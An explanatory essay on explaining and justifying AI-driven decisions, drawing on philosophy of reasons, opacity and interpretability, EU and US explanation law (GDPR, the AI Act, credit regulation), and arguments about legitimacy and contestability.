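# Giving reasons for AI decisions when the reasoning cannot be put into words

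## What counts as explaining or justifying a decision

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets credit, whose X-ray needs a second look, and who gets an interview. Many laws and moral theories give the person affected, the *decision subject*, a claim to an explanation. The practice of asking for reasons developed among humans, who can usually say something when asked why. An AI system may reach its output through billions of small calculations, none of them in words. The demand for reasons may therefore assume that behind a decision lies reasoning that somebody could put into words and defend in conversation. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the demand does assume this, and about what happens to it if the assumption is false.

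Some of that disagreement is about the word "explain", which people use to mean several different things. Two cases help to distinguish them.

### A refused loan and a photograph of an eye

In an invented but ordinary case, a bank uses a scoring model to combine facts about a loan applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, into a single number. The number falls below the bank's cut-off, so the bank sends the applicant a rejection letter.

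In the other case, which is real, a neural network classifies people as male or female from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) cites an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.97 for one such network, which means that, given a random photograph of a woman and a random photograph of a man, it ranks the pair correctly about 97 times in 100. Eye doctors cannot do this without help. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues) reports that 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without their expertise.

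Nobody fully knows what the network picks up. Yamashita and colleagues write that the features responsible "remain elusive" even after researchers apply heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. They also built a statistical model from 42 features that a person can name and measure, including the angles of the main blood vessels, the ovalness of the optic disc and the colour of the retina at nine places. That model classified 80.4% of people over 40 correctly. The comparison with the network is loose, because the 97% "accuracy" they quote for the network seems to be its AUC and the two results come from different populations, but it suggests that the nameable features don't capture everything the network uses. People can still learn some of what the network detects. Delavari's group extracted some distinguishing features from a network and taught them to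 the doctors and the non-experts, and both groups improved from about 50% correct to about 66%, according to VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a news item from a Canadian health research institute.

Patients' sex is already known, so the network's predictions can be checked, and it must have found some cue in the scan. The network that Yamashita and colleagues cite also predicts cardiac complications from the same kind of photograph, though much less well (AUC 0.70). The stakes are higher there, because a doctor could tell a patient about a heart risk based on a cue the doctor cannot name.

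A cue that nobody can name now may be identified later, and it may turn out to be mundane. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks could detect patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, a task that experts generally think impossible. They tested whether body-mass index, disease labels, breast density or bone density explained the result, and none came close. Later that year, in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) studied more than half a million heart ultrasound videos and concluded that confounders (traits that vary along with the one being predicted) account for much of such predictions.

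### Reasons that favour, reasons that move, and causes

Philosophers of action distinguish several kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates *normative reasons*, which count in favour of an action, from *motivating reasons*, the considerations on which somebody actually acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If a corrupt Chancellor introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of the tax. A third kind of reason only explains an action. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is what motivates him, but it never happened, so the fact that explains the killing is that he believed it had.

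A *causal explanation* is broader than any of these. It is an account of what produced an outcome, whether or not anybody had reasons. A *justification* shows that a decision, or the rule or system behind it, is right or at least permissible, which takes more than a normative reason. For example, a low income is a normative reason to refuse a loan, but a wealthy guarantor may be a stronger reason not to, in which case the refusal isn't justified.

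In the loan case, a decision can have one of these without another. Suppose the model relies on postcode, and postcode in that city tracks race. The bank can give a complete causal explanation of the refusal but has no justification for it. Or suppose the applicant's income is too small to cover the repayments, but the model never received the income figure and based the score on something else. There was a good normative reason to refuse, but it played no part in the decision. Now suppose a loan officer replaces the model and refuses because the file shows an old default, which belongs to somebody with the same name. The officer has a motivating reason but no normative one, and, as with Othello, a false belief explains the action. The bank may also be able to show that its model predicts defaults accurately and treats different groups evenly, and may defend its use on that ground, without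 knowing what determined this applicant's score. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) defends a similar position for medical AI, on the ground that reliability gives reason to trust an output without transparency.

If we again remove the officer, it is not obvious that any motivating reason remains. On most accounts in the encyclopedia entry, whoever acts for a reason must at least believe the consideration in question, and it is doubtful that a scoring formula believes anything about the applicant. The people who chose the model and set the cut-off had motives, but only for a policy that was the same for every applicant. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) argues that expecting an AI to explain its reasoning would require far more moral autonomy than we now attribute to AI systems, and that the aim for now is to let the humans who use a system explain *their* decisions.

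Müller thinks that someone who asks "why?" after a rejected credit card application is looking for a justification and not only for causes. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, agrees that people have a claim to the moral reasons for their treatment, and adds two conditions. If the bank tells the applicant that her income was too low, income must have driven the decision, and she must be able to understand the answer. A bank can justify a policy without explaining a particular case, but a justification that cites particular reasons for a particular refusal depends on a true explanation of that refusal. If the bank cites low income when the score depended on something else, it has failed the applicant, even if low income would have been a good reason to refuse her.

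An explanation can be true without justifying the decision. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that once people have a description of a model's rules, they usually judge those rules by intuition, without noticing. They accept a rule that links low income to higher risk because it sounds right. Yet machine learning is valuable partly because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition. If a bank discovered that people who fill in forms in capital letters default more often, anyone could state the rule, but hardly anyone would know whether to accept it. Selbst and Barocas therefore distinguish *inscrutable* models, whose rules people cannot make out, from *nonintuitive* ones, whose rules make no sense to them, and putting a rule into words solves only the first problem.

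A statement about causes can be true without explaining a decision. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, observe that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why the bank denied a loan, but that it explains about as much as a parent's "because I said so". In their view, a reason becomes an explanation only in a context, where it must bear on the purpose of the question, let the hearer act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. The purpose depends on who is asking. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), a system's builders want to know whether it works as intended, while a decision subject is more likely to ask about fair treatment or what to do differently next time.

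### Opacity, and what it is not

Opacity is always relative to a person. The standard definition comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque to them if they could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys had in mind simulations too fast and complex for any group of humans to follow in practice.

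Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, narrow the relevant elements to the steps of an argument that leads to the output. For them, a process is opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification". Surveying a justification means checking it, which is possible only if it is finite in length and a person can get through it in finite time. "Justification" here means the grounds for believing a result, which are easy to confuse with the grounds for thinking that a decision treats someone rightly. A bank's analyst who has checked every step from the application form to the score has surveyed the justification in Durán and Formanek's sense, but has not yet considered whether refusing the application was fair.

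Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that both definitions are too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The retina case seems to support this. Someone with unlimited patience could check every multiplication in the network and find no mistake. She would then know that the output is the correct result of the calculation, but she would still have no idea what about the eye led to that output.

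Secrecy, lack of technical training and complexity can each be mistaken for this problem. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy or by technical illiteracy from opacity that arises from machine learning itself. If the bank uses a simple points table and will not show it, disclosure would solve the applicant's problem. Müller calls this "shallow" opacity, because the powerful party could find the justification if it wanted to. If the bank publishes the table and the applicant cannot read it, she needs an adviser to explain it. Complexity alone does not make a program opaque. Durán and Formanek point out that even a program that only prints "hello world" sets off a cascade of physical changes in a processor, yet it is not opaque to someone who knows the hardware, since that person can treat each familiar component as a single justified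 step. None of these remedies works for the retinal network, whose engineers have full access and full training and know how every component works.

### From numbers to answers

The reason is how such networks are made. Fleisher describes a neural network as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the products, and passes on a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. A unit in a loan network might receive 0.5 for income and 0.2 for debt, with weights of 2 and −3. The sum is (2 × 0.5) − (3 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the unit passes on a signal if its threshold is 0.3. The input layer receives the application or the pixels of the photograph, the output layer gives the classification, and the "hidden" layers between them connect only to other units. The network's *activation* at a given point is the list of numbers that represents its state there.

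A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them across as many as hundreds of billions of connections whenever the network makes a mistake on its examples. So nobody wrote the retinal cue down, and it need not be located in any one unit. Fleisher also worries that even if researchers learned exactly which features of the world each part of a network tracks, those features might well look arbitrary to people.

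A *language model* is a neural network that works on text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into numbers, which pass through the network's layers. The output layer gives a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Unlike the retinal network, a language model can output an explanation. A user can ask why it recommended refusing a loan and get a fluent answer, and many models also write a *chain of thought*, a text that serves as working, before they answer. But the model generates the fluent answer token by token, like all its other text, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that the answer describes the activations behind the recommendation.

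*Interpretability* is the study of what goes on inside a model. *Explainability* is the wider aim of making a model's outputs understandable to people, which need not involve looking inside. (Usage varies; Fleisher, for example, calls a model interpretable if the people concerned can understand it.) LIME, a well-known explainability tool, takes the refused application, makes many copies with a changed salary or debt total, runs them through the original model, and fits a much simpler formula to the results. The formula shows which features mattered most for applicants like this one.

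An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the decision. LIME's simple formula may give the same answers as the model on nearly all of the altered applications, which Fleisher calls local faithfulness, but compute them quite differently. An explanation can also look sensible without being faithful. In the retinal study *Learning from small data*, heat maps for the correct answer often highlighted anatomically relevant regions even when the model's own answer was wrong. A *confabulation* is a false but sincere-sounding account of a process or its content. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the decision, for example that the applicant would have got the loan if she had £3,000 less debt. Such a statement can be true and useful to her even if no one knows how the model works internally.

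That leaves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Do people and institutions that use AI to make decisions owe reasons to the people they make decisions about, and if so, what kind? Must those reasons be verbal, so that one person can state them and another can dispute them, or would some other kind of information do? If they must be verbal, but part of the processing behind a decision cannot be put into words, what should happen to the duty to give reasons, and to the use of the system?

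## What the law requires to be explained

Data protection, AI, employment and credit laws in Europe and the United States include duties to explain automated decisions. These duties fall on organisations such as banks, not on their models. If they presuppose reasoning that somebody can put into words, the bank must find the words and the applicant must be able to understand them. A bank whose model does no verbal reasoning could therefore still comply if the law requires only facts about the decision that the bank can discover and state. Whether the law requires more depends on its wording, which varies a good deal between statutes.

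### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

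Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Scholars therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation, and *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) still treats the question as contested.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February of that year. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. (In *SCHUFA Holding*, a case from 2023, the same court had held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender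 draws strongly on it, so the duty to explain can fall on the scoring company.)

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, pleaded trade secrecy and lost. It had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. But the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

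The company gave her nothing further, and the city council of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company had to tell her. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

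The Court of Justice, however, held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Even when the process is complex, the company must explain it concisely and intelligibly. Handing over a complex formula, "such as an algorithm", or describing every step in detail does not meet that standard.

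A legally sufficient explanation can leave out most of what the system did, which is quite far from Durán and Formanek's standard that a person must be able to survey every step. The expert's list would have largely met that standard for a statistician, but CK is the person who has to understand the answer, and a complete list of steps could make that harder.

The judges were less exact about what the explanation must contain. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used them. The judges also repeated official guidance that companies should find simple ways to describe "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in the decision. They suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient,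 meaning that the company would tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. Because they left that decision to the national court, a company cannot assume that a counterfactual will always be enough.

The word "principles" does not seem to require that the scoring system follow maxims that somebody could recite. The judges read "logic" broadly, as covering "a wide range of 'logics'", and they took "procedure" and "principles" from the Czech and Polish versions of the regulation, which use words with those meanings where the English version has "logic". They also wrote that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they can "understand the reasons which led to" it. If a counterfactual can be enough, those reasons can be facts about CK that made a difference to her score, even if no person or machine weighed them in words.

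The suggestion works for credit scoring because the inputs, such as debt, income and address, already have names. A company can tell an applicant that lower debts would have changed the result without knowing how the model works internally. If a clinic relied entirely on a network like the retinal one to decide who gets a cardiac referral, it could truthfully tell a patient that the network used a photograph of her eye, but she would learn almost nothing from that. The clinic could also find a change in the pixels that would have altered the output, but she could not interpret it. The judgment does not deal with inputs of this kind. Under its reasoning, the clinic could not use the network's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain the decision, even though it might have no explanation the patient could understand.

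The judges treated secrecy as a separate problem. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The ruling helps where the opacity is only shallow, in Müller's sense.

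### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR duty applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer genuinely considers the score before refusing a loan, the decision may fall outside the duty. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers many of these mixed cases. *Article 86*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of "the role of the AI system" in reaching the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

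The right applies when an organisation using an AI system (a "deployer") bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical product, not because it is listed in Annex III. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that the article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect alongside the GDPR.

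Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not mention the system's logic. A bank can describe the role of its model without looking inside it, for instance by saying that the model scored the application and that officers refuse nearly everyone below a certain score. "The main elements of the decision taken" is harder to interpret. If the officer weighed the score against the applicant's savings and a letter from her employer, the officer can list those as the main elements. If the officer just followed the score, the score is the main element, and telling the applicant this gives her little more than the "because I said so" that Besold and Uckelman warn about.

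Some commentators read the article as requiring more than that. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), holds that the information people receive under Article 86 must enable them to challenge the decision effectively. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a study of credit scoring, argues for a broad interpretation of "explanation" because it finds the technical methods for generating explanations inadequate. It also notes that Article 86 was added late in the drafting of the Act, which may partly explain its loose wording. BEUC's reading fits the Court of Justice's approach to the GDPR, where the information is meant to let people contest the decision. Under BEUC's reading, a bank whose officers defer to the score would have to say something about what lowered it.

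There is also some confusion about when the right begins. In July 2026 EU lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which delays much of the AI Act. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the obligations of those who provide and operate them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Omnibus does not move Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had given consumers the same date in a manual written before the change.

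The right to an explanation may have no practical effect until December 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the classification rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus also rewrites Article 111. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed chapter takes effect, that article applies the Act to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this means that a bank owes no Article 86 explanation before 2 December 2027, and none afterwards for as long as it keeps its current loan-scoring model without significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court could still reject the literal reading because Annex III already lists the systems concerned and lawmakers left Article 86 where it was.

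Directive 2024/2831, a more specialised EU law, comes closer to requiring a conversation. It protects people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Dirutigliano and Baldini describe its Article 11 as a detailed right to human review that includes an explanation. A platform that suspends or closes a worker's account, or refuses payment, must give written reasons, even if an automated system made the decision. It must also give the worker access to a contact person who can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision, and must ensure that this person has the training and authority to do the job.

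### Credit refusals in the United States

The American duty to explain credit refusals dates from the 1970s, well before lenders began to use complex machine-learning models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons, either immediately or on request. Telling applicants that they did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not enough.

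The statute requires reasons, but under the official commentary on Regulation B they can be very thin. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" will do. If the lender used a scoring system, it must name factors that the system actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's own example is the age of the applicant's car. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention a finding that dog ownership is associated with lower creditworthiness, and a lender that scored it could satisfy this duty by writing "dog ownership." In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the law addresses inscrutable models but not nonintuitive ones, because the lender must tell the applicant which factors mattered but not why they should matter.

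In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that oversees consumer lending, published circulars that applied this duty to complex models. In the bureau's view, lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned them against ticking the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if that was not the real one. The bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty remains. A court could still reach the same interpretation from the regulation, which has no exception for lenders who do not understand their own models.

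Colorado has recently reduced what organisations must explain. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required them to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. An organisation that uses such a tool must give the consumer a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice must also describe the decision and tell the consumer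 how to ask for more information about the tool and the data it used.

Neither account of the new law mentions a duty to state principal reasons. Consumers can instead correct false data and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", though the Colorado General Assembly notes that the act gives them no new right to sue. The state attorney general must issue rules on the content of the notice by 1 January 2027, so the notice requirement may become more demanding. The law is due to apply from the same day, but in May 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

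### What the duties presuppose

The table sorts these duties by the information that the decision subject receives. Some laws appear more than once because they combine several kinds.

| Information owed | Where the duty appears | Example | What the organisation must be able to put into words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | AI Act, Article 86; Colorado SB 26-189 | "A model scored your application, and an officer followed the score" | How it used the output |
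| Main factors | US credit law; GDPR; arguably Article 86 | "Your debts and your length of residence counted most" | Which inputs mattered |
| Counterfactual information | GDPR, as a possible way to comply | "With £3,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" | How the output changes with the input |
| Statement of reasons | Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), Article 11 | "We closed your account because customers reported 12 missing parcels" | The grounds for the decision |

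US credit law calls its notice a statement of reasons, but it belongs with the main factors, because a list of inputs satisfies it.

An organisation can meet a duty to describe an AI system's role in a decision even if the system's reasoning cannot be put into words, because the organisation knows how it uses the output. Duties to state the main factors or give a counterfactual take more work, because somebody has to find out how the output depends on the input. They can then state what they found without knowing how the model gets from one to the other, as long as people can understand the output and have words for the inputs.

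Under the platform workers' directive, by contrast, the platform needs grounds that its staff can state to the worker and discuss when she replies. A contact person who knows only that a score fell below a threshold can report that fact, but has no grounds to discuss. The grounds could come from the platform's own rules, such as a rule about missing parcels, with the model used only to find the accounts that broke it. The duty therefore assumes that the organisation can state its reasons, even if the model's reasoning cannot be put into words. If the model closes accounts because of a pattern that nobody can describe, the platform has no such grounds to offer. Dirutigliano and Baldini see a similar difficulty wherever an explanation has to justify a decision, as in public administration, because a system built on correlations offers likelihoods without a "why".

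The law requires an explanation to be faithful as well as intelligible. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons given to be factors that the system "actually" scored. Dun & Bradstreet's statement that it had weighted CK's data equally was short and easy to understand, but it accompanied a favourable score that did not match the refusal. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain how it obtained the result that counted against her, and why that result differed from the one it had sent her.

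How faithful an explanation must be to the model depends on the kind of information it gives. A bank can test a counterfactual by running its real model again with the lower debt figure. If the model then approves the loan, the statement is true, whatever happens inside the model. A list of main factors is riskier, especially if it comes from a simpler formula that imitates the model, as with LIME. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that such after-the-fact methods only approximate a complex model, so a right to explanation is feasible only for models simple enough to trace. This is a fair objection to approximated factor lists, but it overlooks counterfactuals that a bank has checked on the model itself. *We Need Explanation Cards* proposes a milder remedy, a card with each explanation that sets out its limitations. The card could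 stop an applicant from trusting a rough factor list too much, but it would not correct errors in the list.

The same requirement affects banks that use language models. If a bank sends an applicant the model's own account of a refusal, it cannot know without independent evidence whether that account describes what the model did.

It is hard for applicants to notice a false explanation. CK had an obvious clue because her good score did not fit with the refusal, but someone given a low score and a plausible list of factors has none. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it, and its expert's list of other people's scores would have helped her do so. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list or expressly require that she be able to check the explanation herself. If the proof includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company must show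 it to an authority or a court, which may decide that CK cannot see it.

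## Whether people are owed reasons they can answer

A bank can comply with most of these laws by telling a refused applicant a few true facts. Several philosophers think it also has a moral duty to give her reasons she can question and respond to. If they are right, a system whose processing cannot be put into words can be a moral problem even when it breaks no law, because it may leave the applicant with nothing to argue against.

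### The argument, step by step

1. Anyone who exercises power over people must be able to justify it to them.
2. A decision is justified to a person only if she can question it and answer the reasons given for it.
3. She can do that only if the basis of the decision is available in a form she can understand.
4. Some AI decisions have no basis in such a form.
5. So those decisions are illegitimate, meaning that nobody has the right to impose them.

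"In words" enters at step 3, though the step doesn't mention it. People can understand some things without words, such as a chart or two photographs side by side. But to object to a decision, the applicant has to say what is wrong with it, so she needs a claim that could be false or a reason that could be a bad one. A photograph is neither. Once step 2 requires questions and answers, "a form she can understand" comes to mean a statement. (The philosopher Robert Brandom builds a whole account of reasoning on the practice of asking for and giving reasons.)

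A bigger problem is that "basis" can mean either the grounds on which the bank defends the refusal or the processing that produced the score. Steps 1 to 3 are most plausible if it means grounds, and step 4 is most plausible if it means processing. If the meaning changes between steps 3 and 4, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a bank could state good grounds for a refusal even if nobody could put the model's processing into words. The argument's supporters disagree about which meaning it needs.

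### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and a year later he is executed, still not knowing it. Because nobody has shown him the rules, he cannot obey them or prove that he did.

Josef K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to have a say in what the rules are, to adjust one's conduct to them, and to challenge mistakes and unfairness. People have a strong interest in being able to do these things when an institution has authority over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it. Examples are a welfare office, and a bank in a society where people need credit to get on. A film recommendation isn't important enough to give people this interest.

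Vredenburgh then works out what information would serve this interest. To influence or challenge a rule, people need a *rule-based normative explanation*, which states the rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in this case. To adjust their conduct, they need a *rule-based causal explanation*, which combines the rule with general facts about what produces the results it rewards. A bank would give a normative explanation if it said that it refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income because many of them fail to repay. It would give a causal explanation if it also said that people who clear their most expensive debt first usually keep up their payments. The causal part covers what makes people repay loans, not how the model arrived at this applicant's score.

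People usually don't need the decision-maker's motivating reasons either. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian government system, later known as Robodebt, that looked for overpaid benefits by averaging each person's yearly income across every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The system treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight and sends her a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning how the system had produced their own notice.

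The Robodebt case is good evidence that knowing a rule helps people defend themselves. It is weaker evidence about systems whose processing cannot be put into words, because Robodebt's rule was a line of arithmetic that anybody could have written down.

Evidence that something has gone wrong may not be enough for people who aren't given reasons. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what a "red" score might mean. They need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant before they can see that it may not be. Vredenburgh would also give people free access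 to experts and advocates, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers.

For complex models, Vredenburgh accepts a high-level description of the rules, which engineers can get by building a simpler model that gives similar answers. As with LIME, the simpler model may be wrong about the case in dispute, and Vredenburgh agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful. If no adequate description exists, what people are owed depends on the stakes. When a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, the right rules out opaque procedures that give them no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough. So even for Vredenburgh, step 5 holds only for some decisions.

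### Answering to the public

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) changes who "them" refers to in step 1. Governments and technology companies use computational systems to govern people, such as when they allocate welfare or remove posts. Lazar argues that this power is legitimate only if it meets a *publicity requirement*: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those in power are following proper rules and have the authority to act.

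Lazar imagines a town that wants 100 special litter constables. A secret system picks them at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The constable cannot prove any authority, and you cannot check. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority at all, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

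On this view, those in power owe the explanation mainly to the political community, which includes the person affected. Its representatives can sometimes do the questioning. An army that uses AI against an enemy owes an explanation to the elected politicians who oversee it, but not to the enemy. Those in power also don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could if asked.

Much of what Lazar wants explained lies outside the model: which rules the institution applied, what data it used, who authorised the system and who is responsible for it. Lazar says publicity doesn't require a technical account of how an inscrutable model works. So Lazar mostly uses "basis" to mean the institution's grounds for its decision.

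Lazar also wants evidence that a system responds to features that matter for the decision. A person who runs their life by horoscope, and by luck does well, is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. In Lazar's view, the same is true of a community whose officials rely on processes nobody understands. This second demand is much harder to meet, because a welfare agency using a network like the retinal one could publish its rules, data and chain of command and still be unable to show that the network responded to anything relevant.

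Other writers connect explanation to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *public reason*, that those in power should act on reasons that members of the community could not reasonably reject. Maclure (2021) applies this idea to AI. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* lists Maclure and Lazar among those who think AI systems need explanations to be democratically legitimate. Jürgen Habermas's related principle is that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a free discussion. Both ideas apply most naturally to rules. A community could discuss whether banks may use a certain kind of score, and on what data, even if nobody could explain how one applicant's score came about.

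An explanation can be in plain words and still fail step 2. Pamuk raises this problem with counterfactual explanations. Suppose a child protection agency uses an algorithm to judge which children are at risk, and tells a couple that they can keep their child if they move to a new home. The explanation is clear and may be true, but the parents cannot ask why moving would help, and they can hardly refuse. Pamuk argues that such explanations give people more power to get what they want, but also give the state more power over how they live. Pamuk would instead justify the whole system to the public, by standards the public has set politically.

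"Illegitimate" in step 5 also has more than one meaning. Lazar distinguishes legitimacy, which means that those who hold power keep to the proper limits and procedures, from authority, which means that they have the right to use that power at all. Step 5, as worded, is about authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) uses the sociological sense, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it believe that it is rightful. It cites research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give them reasons they can understand. Without such reasons, even accurate decisions can look arbitrary. This research gives governments a good reason to explain their decisions, but it can't show that a decision lacks legitimacy or authority in Lazar's sense, because people may be mistaken about whether a power is rightful.

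### Contesting a machine in court

The idea of answering back is most literal in court. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask why people should be able to contest AI tools that assist judges, and find that the answer depends on the theory of fair procedure.

In the law-and-economics tradition, a chance to contest a decision is worth having if the errors it prevents would cost more than it does. Ronald Dworkin held instead that a person whom the law favours has a right to win even if society as a whole loses by it, so she needs the means to expose errors. In "dignitarian" theories, the chance to contest matters for its own sake, because it treats people as rational agents who take part in decisions about themselves. In relational theories, a court should treat people as equal members of society and listen to them, even when nothing they say could change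 the result.

These differences affect how faithful an explanation must be. The Brazilian system INACIA uses a language model to sort cases by whether they are grounded in law, and to write out its reasons. If the purpose is to correct errors, the text has to match what led to the sorting. Otherwise a litigant may spend her time refuting a reason that played no part. A plausible text might be enough if the purpose is only to let her take part, because she can discuss it with the judge, who may well have relied on it too.

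Metikoš and van Domselaar think a plausible text is not enough. They warn of "procedural fetishism", in which people follow a fair procedure in form only while the errors continue. They prefer the relational theory, but add that litigants need a real chance of getting mistakes corrected. This requires explanations specific to the case and faithful to the system, even if courts must sometimes use a simpler and less accurate model. They also point out that many litigants lack the money, time or expertise to use even a good explanation.

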